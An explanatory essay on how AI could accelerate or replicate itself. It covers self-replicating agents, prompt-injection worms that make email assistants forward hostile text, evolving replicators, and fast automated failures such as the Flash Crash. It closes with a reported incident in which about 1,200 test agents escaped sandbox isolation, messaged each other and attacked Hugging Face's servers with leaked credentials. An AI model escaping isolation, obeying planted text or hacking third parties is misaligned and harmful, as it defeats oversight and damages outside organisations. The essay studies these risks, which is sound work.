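Anthropic argues that AI research rarely advances through sudden insights. In its view, most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, AI could speed up research considerably even if people had to supply the occasional new idea. This is plausible for the near future, but people would still do part of the work, which would limit the speedup. By Amdahl's law, if people kept doing 5 percent of the work at their present speed, research could go at most 20 times faster.

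Models may also take over some of that 5 percent. Anthropic studied 129 moments when a researcher using Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the November 2025 model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and the April 2026 model's suggestion 64 percent of the time. But at another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models are improving at spotting poor decisions, but these results don't suggest that they choose better than researchers in general.

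The evidence so far supports an acceleration in which people still do essential work, and it is strongest for tasks with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI likewise found that progress in AI capabilities has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to other kinds of work. None of these studies measures p or q for a system that does all the research itself.

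### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Researchers also disagree about what would happen if AI could do all the thinking in AI research. The research relies on experiments, which need chips. If a developer suddenly had a million excellent AI researchers, most of them might have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, so each additional one could leave less compute for experiments.

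Suppose half the time in a research project goes to thinking and coding and the other half to waiting for experiments. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the project would only go twice as fast. Anthropic has already noticed a similar limit, as its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. It expects that if AI fully automated its own development, the speed of progress would depend on compute and on how quickly AI found more efficient methods. It also thinks shortages of chips or electricity might halt the current trend first.

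Eth and Davidson discuss two versions of this objection, that training a new model from scratch takes months and that useful experiments often need a lot of compute. They reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for training and experiments in the past. If this continues, the same chips can run more experiments each year, and both constraints ease as the software improves.

TasteVal provides some support for this reply. If better judgement made the experiments in the example above 2.3 times as efficient, and thinking took no time, the whole project would go 4.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that improving research judgement alone would set off a runaway acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, because all their problems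 used a single chip and leading developers run experiments that are many times larger.

More thinking can also replace some experiments, though perhaps not many. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 percent and its total cost by 53 percent. The estimate was so uncertain that the real gain could have been zero.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. However, Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. This makes it hard to judge how reassuring or alarming the finding is.

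*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which assesses AI systems that carry out research projects, argues that compute is not what limits them. Epoch AI's test also suggests this, since the two models had plenty of chip time and used some of it to chase lucky results. Compute matters less while AI systems are poor at choosing experiments, but it could become the main constraint once they are good at it.

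### Where the two loops could meet

More capable models are already better at replicating themselves, as success rates in Palisade's test rose across successive Claude models. Better models could also find more machines to use or earn more money, which would let them copy themselves faster.

Escaped copies would find it much harder to improve their own capability. They would need money, suitable chips and research skill. The OpenRSI Index, a set of AI research tasks, gives an idea of the costs. One task is to train a series of small models from scratch, the largest with about 2.5 billion weights. Each run takes 18,432 H100 hours, which would cost about $46,000 at $2.50 an hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use. A hundred copies that each had $14 a day left after paying for their own compute, as in the earlier example, could save that much in 33 days. But the resulting models would be much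 weaker than the one the copies were already running, and the same money would pay for about 43 more copies.

Training a model to compete with the best would cost far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Ten thousand copies with the same daily surplus would need almost two years to save $100 million, even if they spent none of it on growing. By then the leading developers would have moved on to better models. Training a large model also requires thousands of closely connected chips, which a population scattered over stolen or rented machines would not have.

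Additional training for an existing open-weight model is more realistic. Another OpenRSI task, which trains a Qwen model with 122 billion weights on problems from five fields, takes 20,864 hours, or about $52,000. A moderately successful population could afford that, but it is less clear whether it could do the work well, given how two of the leading models did in Epoch AI's test with people providing the chips. The cheapest way for the copies to improve might be to wait for somebody to release a better open-weight model and download it. They would then depend on people for new capabilities and improve only as fast as everyone else's software.

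Copying is more likely to lead to more capable AI inside a leading developer's own data centre than among escaped copies. The data centre has the most capable models' weights, the code for training new models, years of experimental results and large numbers of connected chips. The developer's staff also run many copies of the model to do AI research, so the copies don't need to escape, steal or earn anything. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American developer will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, mostly through AI.

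In such a place each loop can directly strengthen the other. If the AI researchers find a way to run the model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many researchers to look for the next improvement, though Amdahl's limit and the shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the benefit. Neither loop requires the weights to leave the building, so security measures against a model escaping would not slow this growth. The developer can still turn the machines off, but that would halt its own research while its competitors continued theirs.

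## What exactly is copied, and can the copies evolve?

Researchers who write about self-replicating AI may mean copies of a model's weights, copies of an agent's harness and instructions, or text that leads each model reading it to pass it on. Smaller copies spread faster but depend more on other people's equipment.

| What is copied | Typical size | What a copy needs | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
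| Weights | 28 gigabytes to 2 terabytes | Suitable chips, and a harness in order to act | Whoever controls the machine |
| Harness and instructions | About 50 kilobytes of unique files | An ordinary server and access to a model | The server's host or the model's provider |
| Text alone | Often less than a page | An assistant that reads it, obeys it and can send messages | The assistant's operator, the messaging service or the model's developer |

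### Copying the agent without the model

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by a writer who uses the name eggsyntax, is about copies of the harness and instructions. Its main example is OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a long-running personal assistant. OpenClaw agents differ only in a few text files that describe their personality and aims. Anyone can download the rest of the program. The model usually runs on an AI company's servers.

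To replicate, such an agent has to rent a server, install OpenClaw, copy its files across and start the program. Even if the files had grown to a megabyte, they would upload in about a second over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, whereas a terabyte of model weights would take more than nine days.

The essay argues that these "personality self-replicators" are a different threat from copies of a model. They need much less skill to spread, so they will probably appear sooner, but eggsyntax expects them to do less harm and compares them to computer viruses. A company can disable every replicator that uses its model, wherever it runs, by refusing its requests, which nobody can do to copies that carry their own weights.

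This protection has weakened since March. The essay assumed that only the most advanced models could run an agent for long, and few companies sell access to those. By October, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 could direct the whole replication process in Zhou and Freeman's test, although on unlocked devices. Any company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, so an agent that loses one provider may find another. Providers also have to distinguish the agent's requests from those of customers' harmless agents, which may look much the same.

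### Text that models pass on

Text does nothing until a model reads it, just as a computer virus does nothing until someone starts its host program. In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described a text-based worm that spread between AI email assistants. They called it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. An assistant that read an infected email treated part of it as instructions and copied that text into emails it sent, where other assistants could read it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of such attacks, lists spam and leaked data among the effects. The worm didn't have to break into a computer or install any software. But the researchers tested it on assistants they had set up themselves, so the study does not show how well it would get past a commercial email service's filters.

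The reproduction number of such a text is the number of people each infected assistant writes to, multiplied by the share who have a susceptible assistant and by the chance that this assistant obeys. Suppose an assistant writes to 20 people, 10 percent of them have a susceptible assistant, and 30 percent of those assistants obey. The reproduction number is 0.6, and the text dies out. If half the recipients have a susceptible assistant, the number is 3, and the text could spread within minutes if the assistants send email without waiting for approval. But a developer who trains a widely used model to ignore the text protects all of that model's users at once.

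Text can also lose its effect as agents pass it on, because they often summarise or paraphrase what they read. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested this on three open-source agent frameworks. Their text, which they had optimised to keep its effect when reworded, made three hops between different frameworks without human help after the first message. The copies did not have to match word for word, as long as each one still led the next agent to pass it on.

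Some text replicates without anyone designing it to. *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* (Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at LMU Munich that repeatedly fed a model's answer back to it as the next prompt. A prompt is self-replicating if the model's answer is an exact copy of it. The researchers also counted cycles, in which the same prompt returned at regular intervals. The smallest of their three models, with 0.5 billion weights, settled into one of these patterns after a median of 13 steps, and the 1.1-billion-weight model did so after a median of 21. The 7-billion-weight model took about 191 steps on average.

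The small models mostly ended up exchanging polite offers of help. In another experiment, all three models rewrote a shared set of prompts that began as passages from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in several languages. After more than 900 messages, all three were writing in English about a mistake in some web-page code. These texts persisted because the models kept being asked to respond. The texts had no way to reach new models, so the experiments show how easily repetition arises but provide little evidence about spread.

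People can also spread AI personas. In 2025, some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o became attached to "awakened" personas, characters that claimed to be conscious, and posted prompts online that let others call up the same character. *Persona self-replication experiment*, an April 2026 report, describes how OpenAI ended this by training its models not to support such personas, sending suspicious conversations to a different model and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat service, despite protests.

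The experiment tested whether a persona could move to new weights with help. The researchers first trained a copy of GPT-4o to favour an awakened persona. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified what a successor should preserve, and the researchers trained an ordinary GPT-4o on 50 conversations based on that specification. When both models had the persona's prompt, the original recognised its own answers in only 29 of 50 comparisons with its successor's, which is no better than chance.

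The original did even worse against an untrained GPT-4o with the same prompt, mistaking that model's answers for its own 39 times out of 50. Most of the successor's resemblance to the original therefore seems to have come from the prompt. The training had some effect, since the successor preferred the awakened identity even without the prompt. A similar attempt with a Llama model changed its preference only slightly.

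### What evolution requires

Copies evolve by natural selection if they inherit traits, those traits vary, and some variants leave more successors than others. The ecologist Thomas Ray showed in the early 1990s, with a system called Tierra, that this doesn't require biology. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself inside a simulated computer. The system occasionally altered an instruction at random, and when memory filled up it deleted programs, mostly the oldest.

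Nobody specified what the programs should evolve into. Shorter ones soon appeared because they took less time to copy. Some, only 45 instructions long, were parasites that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Resistant programs evolved in response, followed by others that exploited the parasites. But Ray had designed the programming language so that altered programs would often still run, whereas a random change to ordinary software usually does nothing or breaks it.

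Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will evolve even if they do not copy themselves. Companies already keep what works in one model when they build the next, and they imitate successful competitors, which is enough for inheritance. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour selfish systems, meaning ones whose behaviour spreads their own traits at other people's expense, whether or not they intend it. For example, an agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law. If the first agent makes more money, other companies will copy it.

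The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the result depends on who does the selecting. People choose which AI systems to keep, much as farmers choose which animals to breed, and they mostly want systems that are helpful and obedient. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the same point and suggests that this selection is more likely to produce flattery than a drive for power. This is a good answer to the claim that competition must produce a drive for power. It is less reassuring about Hendrycks's example, because a company that profits from an agent's discreet lawbreaking may choose to keep that agent.

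In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They think AI is moving toward ecosystem scenarios. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees because people still do the choosing, even when thousands of users modify open-weight models for their own purposes. But he accepts that AI systems reproducing without supervision could evolve selfish traits and would be hard to eradicate. A population of escaped copies would be such a case, so the two sides disagree mainly about how close it is. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), point out that regulators have no agreed way to measure how close it is.

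An unsupervised population needs variation to evolve, but computers can copy a file exactly. A program can check for errors by comparing a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, before and after copying. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance of missing a random error is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If a system plans ahead and has goals, it would also have a reason to keep its copies exact, because successors with different goals are less likely to achieve its own.

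This objection is strong for an agent's weights but weaker for the rest of the agent. An OpenClaw agent adds to its own files as it works, so two copies with different experiences soon have different instructions. An agent could protect the files that state its goals and still let its methods vary. A careful agent also cannot stop a less careful one from producing altered copies, which will become more common if they spread faster.

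### Hintze's self-replicating models

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden tested whether language models themselves could evolve and considered five ways a model might reproduce.

| How the model reproduces | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies its weights exactly | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Writes a program that trains its offspring | Mistakes in writing out the program | Selection improves copying |
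| Copies its weights with random changes | The changes to the weights | Dies out, stops changing or barely improves |
| Teaches its offspring from its own output | Mistakes in the output | Offspring learn only part of what the parent knows |
| Copies its weights, then trains the copy further | Changes to the training text | Not tested |

The second method follows von Neumann's scheme. A short program, which Hintze calls the genome, trains a small model to memorise the program's own text. When prompted, the model writes out the text, and a sealed test environment runs the result to train the next model. The model chooses each character at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations.

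In the first version, the genome was 1,791 bytes long and the model had about 1.2 million weights. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring genomes were exact copies, and every mistake was fatal because it broke the program. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores when it runs a program. A harmless misspelling in a comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, which showed that the models could inherit variation.

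To test selection, Hintze started with a model that copied its genome exactly only 5.5 percent of the time. Each of 100 models received the same amount of compute and used whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring. After 16 generations, the models made exact copies 92 percent of the time. The improvement came from two mutations, each of which merged two lines of settings and disabled both. The resulting models memorised their genomes better.

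Selection could also wipe out a population. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how little training they required. A mutant that hardly trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation, but its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

In another experiment, a single line of descent learned to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It reached a perfect score after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. Traits that were not selected for got worse. A line that began with 100 facts could answer only 84 questions about them after 300 steps, because mistakes had built up in the text.

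The third method avoids retraining by having the model write a program that copies its weights and changes a few at random. These populations also had to learn the block-catching task, and their average accuracy rose only from 50 percent to between 57 and 60 percent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated.

Twelve populations survived at that rate because they stopped mutating. In each, the model had begun to write two extra characters that turned the mutation command into a comment, so the computer skipped it. Copies with this change did well because none of their offspring had fatal mutations. Living things also tend to evolve lower mutation rates, but they can't reach zero as a language model can. Once a model does, its descendants stop evolving. When Hintze prevented exact copies from reproducing, all 80 further populations died out.

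These models were thousands of times smaller than any useful chatbot. A large model can't output everything it has learned in one genome, so its offspring would have to be trained on samples of its output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights that its developer had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. After training on about two billion tokens from its parent, the offspring could usually reproduce the genome. But on a set of benchmarks, its advantage over guessing was only about a third of the parent's.

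That took about two days on a specialised chip, which costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long. More training would help, but Hintze's best estimate was that the offspring would level off at about 41 percent of the parent's advantage. If every generation lost as much, the third would keep only 7 percent of the original advantage. Training a population of 100 offspring on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one high-end gaming card. The model sizes also don't match, because the smallest model that wrote a working genome had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

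Given these results, a large model is unlikely to evolve by training its own offspring, but Hintze thinks someone could already breed a tiny replicator to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks. It would be a narrow tool, and a person would have to set up the selection.

### Selection or planning

A capable agent can change faster by deliberately revising its methods than through selection among its copies. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested could revise its approach after a failed attack, without waiting for a better variant to outbreed the others. A useful variant can take a long time to become common. In the earlier worked example with 10 percent removal a day, if one copy in a thousand has a change that halves its removal rate, that variant needs about 138 days to make up half the population, 50 days longer than a single copy needs to become 100,000. An agent that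 worked out the same change could send it to the other copies in minutes.

Selection matters more when people remove copies quickly but not completely. Suppose they remove 25 percent of ordinary copies a day, enough to make the ordinary copies die out, but only 5 percent of a variant that is harder to find. If 10 of 10,000 copies are the variant, the total falls to about 7,100 in the first 23 days, which looks like success. By day 35 it is above 10,000 again, and most of the copies are the variant. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. Boudry expects a long arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

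Planning and selection can also work together. Agents might deliberately change their instructions, and the changes that helped them spread would become more common even if no agent understood why. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues warn that AI systems could pass on improvements they had designed or learned, without relying on chance mutations. Hintze's untested fifth method would make such changes to the weights as well, though the copies would need money for training and some way to tell whether the training had worked.

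In the first weeks of an outbreak, unplanned evolution probably adds little to the risk, and the agents' own ability to adapt matters much more. Evolution becomes a serious concern if a population survives for months while people keep trying to remove it. By then, its most common instructions may be ones that nobody wrote.

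## Why does it matter that software acts faster than people?

A machine with a working off switch can still do serious harm if people realize too late that they should use it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), against the common view that people always keep control of whatever they build. He thought people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but that this could take them until after the machine had finished, when their criticism would be too late to matter.

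Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because the brain gets no information about the body's position. People in charge of a fast machine may be able to stop it but lack the information they need, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. If the apprentice had needed to look up the spell that stops the broom, he might have drowned before he found it.

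Another of his examples involves no great speed. The owner of an automated bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The factory runs slowly enough for him to react, but it makes bottles faster than he finds out that nobody is buying them.

### Speed relative to response

The time people take to respond, T, is the sum of the time to notice a problem, the time to decide what to do and the time to do it. If a population doubles every D hours and nothing slows it down, then by the time people act it has grown by a factor of:

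2^(T/D)

If the number of copies of a process doubles every hour and people take 24 hours to respond, it grows by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million, before they respond. If it doubles every three days instead, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, in the same 24 hours.

| Response time | Doubles every hour | Doubles every day | Doubles every three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
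| 24 hours | 17 million | 2 | 1.26 |
| 30 days | runs out of hosts | 1.1 billion | 1,024 |

If defenders can cope with a replicating population ten times its present size, they have about 3.3 doubling times to act, since 2^3.3 is roughly 10. That is ten days for a population that doubles every three days, but about 28 seconds for the Slammer worm, whose published doubling time is 8.5 seconds.

Premise 3, that the process grows faster than people can respond, therefore depends on T as well as D. If AI worms take days to double, as Zhou and Freeman expect, a competent team that is already watching should have enough time to respond. But T includes the time it takes to notice the worm, and a slow worm may be harder to notice because it causes less disruption each day. A worm that goes unnoticed for a month grows about a thousandfold. A slow replicator can also be dangerous because people can't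 find all the copies or can't agree on who should remove them, and reacting faster does little to solve either problem.

### The Flash Crash

Automated trading is a useful test of Wiener's argument because the programs act in thousandths of a second and exchanges record every trade. No program copies itself, so any runaway effect must come from how the programs interact.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC (2010), which regulate US futures and shares. At 2:32 p.m., in an already unsettled market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

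The program was set to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them again, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although few of the new trades came from anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The program finished the sale in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

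The E-mini fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, including 1.7 percent in the last 15 seconds. Most of that final drop happened in about half a second. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. By 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades had taken place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of 20 minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and some at $100,000. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades. The Flash Crash was unusually easy to repair because trades can be cancelled. Other harms, such as the theft of a file, can't be undone this way.

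Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues whose early results the regulators had used, examined the records of every account trading the E-mini that day and on the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the earlier days. High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The data company Nanex disputed the big seller's role, arguing that the seller never placed orders that would execute immediately, but the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders did execute immediately. US authorities later accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he meant to cancel, though his orders are very unlikely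 to have caused it.

The finding about high-frequency traders is more worrying than a malfunction would be. If Kirilenko and colleagues are right, the fastest programs behaved normally, and testing each one separately might not have revealed any danger.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, software ran out of control at Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new system reused a setting that switched the old code on. The old code had once stopped sending orders when it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer, but Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the old code.

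So the server kept sending orders. Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight unintentionally ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the system at any time, so the damage depended on T. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the fault while the trading continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that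 were working properly, which made those servers run the old code too.

Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and taking the wrong actions. Faster monitoring alone would have helped less than a rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. The SEC also found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Regulators had required brokers to have such automatic controls since 2011. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under that requirement.

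The loss grew quickly, but it did not compound. If it had built up at a steady rate, stopping after 5 minutes instead of 45 would have cut it to a ninth. A process that doubled every five minutes would grow 256-fold in those 40 minutes. A slow decision to stop a process therefore does much more damage when the process copies itself.

### Price swings too quick for anyone

A person watching the Knight system could have intervened. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, argues that markets also produce events too fast for anyone to intervene. An earlier version of the work, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), looked for cases in which a share price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds.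 It found 18,520 between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day.

A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice something and react. The statistical pattern of the price swings changed at around these durations. Swings longer than a second fitted a power law, a distribution common in slower markets, in which larger events become rarer in a regular way. The power law no longer fitted when Johnson and colleagues included shorter swings. They interpreted this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

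They explained the shift with a model in which N traders choose among a limited number of strategies. If there are many more strategies than traders, the traders mostly act differently and their orders partly cancel out, so the typical price swing grows with the square root of N. If there are fewer strategies than traders, many traders do the same thing at once, and the swing grows in proportion to N. With a hundred times as many traders, swings become ten times as large in the first case and a hundred times in the second. Programs that have to act within milliseconds must be simple, which leaves fewer strategies to choose from. Copies of one AI model might also do the same thing at once, because they would tend to react alike to the same news.

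Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, doubt that fast reactions cause most of these swings. They studied 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 such swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of those in 2021 were in American Airlines shares on a single day. The largest price jumps tended to come with small trading volumes, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices usually widened beforehand. Many swings happened just after the start or end of the main trading day. This suggests that prices jumped because few orders were waiting, so even a modest trade could move them a long way. Human traders can also cause such a shortage of orders by cancelling theirs.

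This is a good objection to the claim that a new machine ecology produces the swings, and we can't tell from price records alone who traded. The objection doesn't affect Wiener's point, because nobody can intervene in a one-second event, whatever its cause. But an event that is too fast for people to stop isn't necessarily a disaster. Most of these swings are fairly small, and markets have kept working through thousands of them.

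### What circuit breakers can do

The circuit breaker that paused trading in the E-mini checks for cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the breaker trips if such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, about half a percent at the time. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price.

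The pause breaks the feedback loop and gives buyers time to arrive. CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that the E-mini stopped falling when the pause began, while the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling steeply. CME Group was defending its own product, but the CFTC and SEC staffs describe the same sequence. Shares already had market-wide circuit breakers, but these did not trip that day because the overall fall was too small.

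Regulators then introduced a five-minute pause in trading for any large company's shares that moved 10 percent within five minutes. Most of the swings that Johnson and colleagues counted would have been much too small to trigger such a pause. The pauses also did not save Knight. Its trades moved the prices of 37 companies' shares by more than 10 percent, but pausing one company's shares would not have stopped the faulty software from trading the others.

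Circuit breakers also can't stop a fall that has a good reason. US exchanges halted all trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and prices still fell a long way. Breakers can even make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that closed trading for the day after a 7 percent drop. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the breaker halted trading.

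Narayanan and Kapoor used the circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash as an example of how people can slow machines down. The record supports their point where one institution, such as an exchange, controls the place where the machines interact and can pause them all. No institution has that control over a worm on the open internet.

### Interacting military systems

In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, draws on the Flash Crash to warn of a "flash war", in which two countries' automated systems respond to each other and escalate a conflict before commanders understand what is happening. Rival armed forces keep their software secret, so neither can test in advance how the two systems will interact. Each also has a reason to make its own system faster. No outside authority can pause the fighting or undo the damage,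 whereas a stock exchange can pause trading and cancel trades afterwards.

Wiener worried about machines that would control "push-button" war. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. He thought that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

No flash war has happened, so this part of the argument rests on analogy. The analogy is weaker for weapons that have to travel, such as ships and aircraft, because people usually have minutes or hours to think before they arrive. It is stronger for missile defence and attacks on computer networks, where waiting for a person to decide may mean losing.

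### Automatic defences

Defenders can use fast software too. If a program detects and isolates copies within a minute, a population that doubles every hour grows by only about 1 percent before the response. People don't have to be as fast as the process if they have set up automated defenses that are. The five-second pause in Chicago is evidence for this, and an automatic limit on orders would probably have saved Knight most of the money it lost.

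But an automatic defence also removes people from the decision. They choose the rule beforehand, without knowing the circumstances it will face, and they may be too slow to correct it if it is wrong. The Flash Crash is evidence of this too. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, designed to give staff time to assess a sudden fall. On 6 May 2010 the pauses worked as intended, and each was a sensible precaution for the firm that used it. But so many firms stopped trading at about the same time that some shares had almost no buyers left, which made the second half of the crash worse. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only part of the market, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

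The exchange's pause applied to everyone at once, lasted five seconds and left the next decision to people. A defence that strikes back at the apparent attacker has none of these advantages, and if it picks the wrong target, the mistake may be impossible to undo. Wiener advised being quite sure that the purpose of machines that act fast and irrevocably is the one we really want, and his advice applies equally to machines built to stop other machines. Automatic quarantine of infected computers is closer to the exchange's pause, since somebody can reconnect them later, but cutting off a hospital's computers by mistake could do far more harm than five seconds without trading.

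## Can unsupervised agents get out of hand without copying themselves?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of them had copied itself; OpenAI's researchers had started them all to test their hacking skills. The company did not connect them to the attack until 20 July, nine days after most of them had joined it.

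In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstruct what happened from the agents' messages and records of their reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on the same day as their report.

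### How it unfolded

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Every agent had its own sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be closed off from the internet and from other agents. But the sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal store, where an agent could leave traces for others to find.

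Agents had already used the store this way during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it, and agents that found such notes added their own. By late May some agents had also reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed. Heavy traffic from agents brought the store down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, but the people leading the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July.

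| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent stuck on its task posts a request for help, which starts a new message board |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, morning | The first agent passes its notes to another with the same task and more time left |
| 10 July, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posts them |
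| 11 July, early morning | The same agent gets confidential data out of a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents join in over the next few hours |
| 11 July, afternoon | Another agent manages to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four of its private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

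### Impossible tasks

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks can't be solved as intended, because the flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents were also more likely to take part if OpenAI had allowed them more reasoning. An agent that was trained to persist and had a large budget for an impossible task had plenty of time to look for another way to pass.

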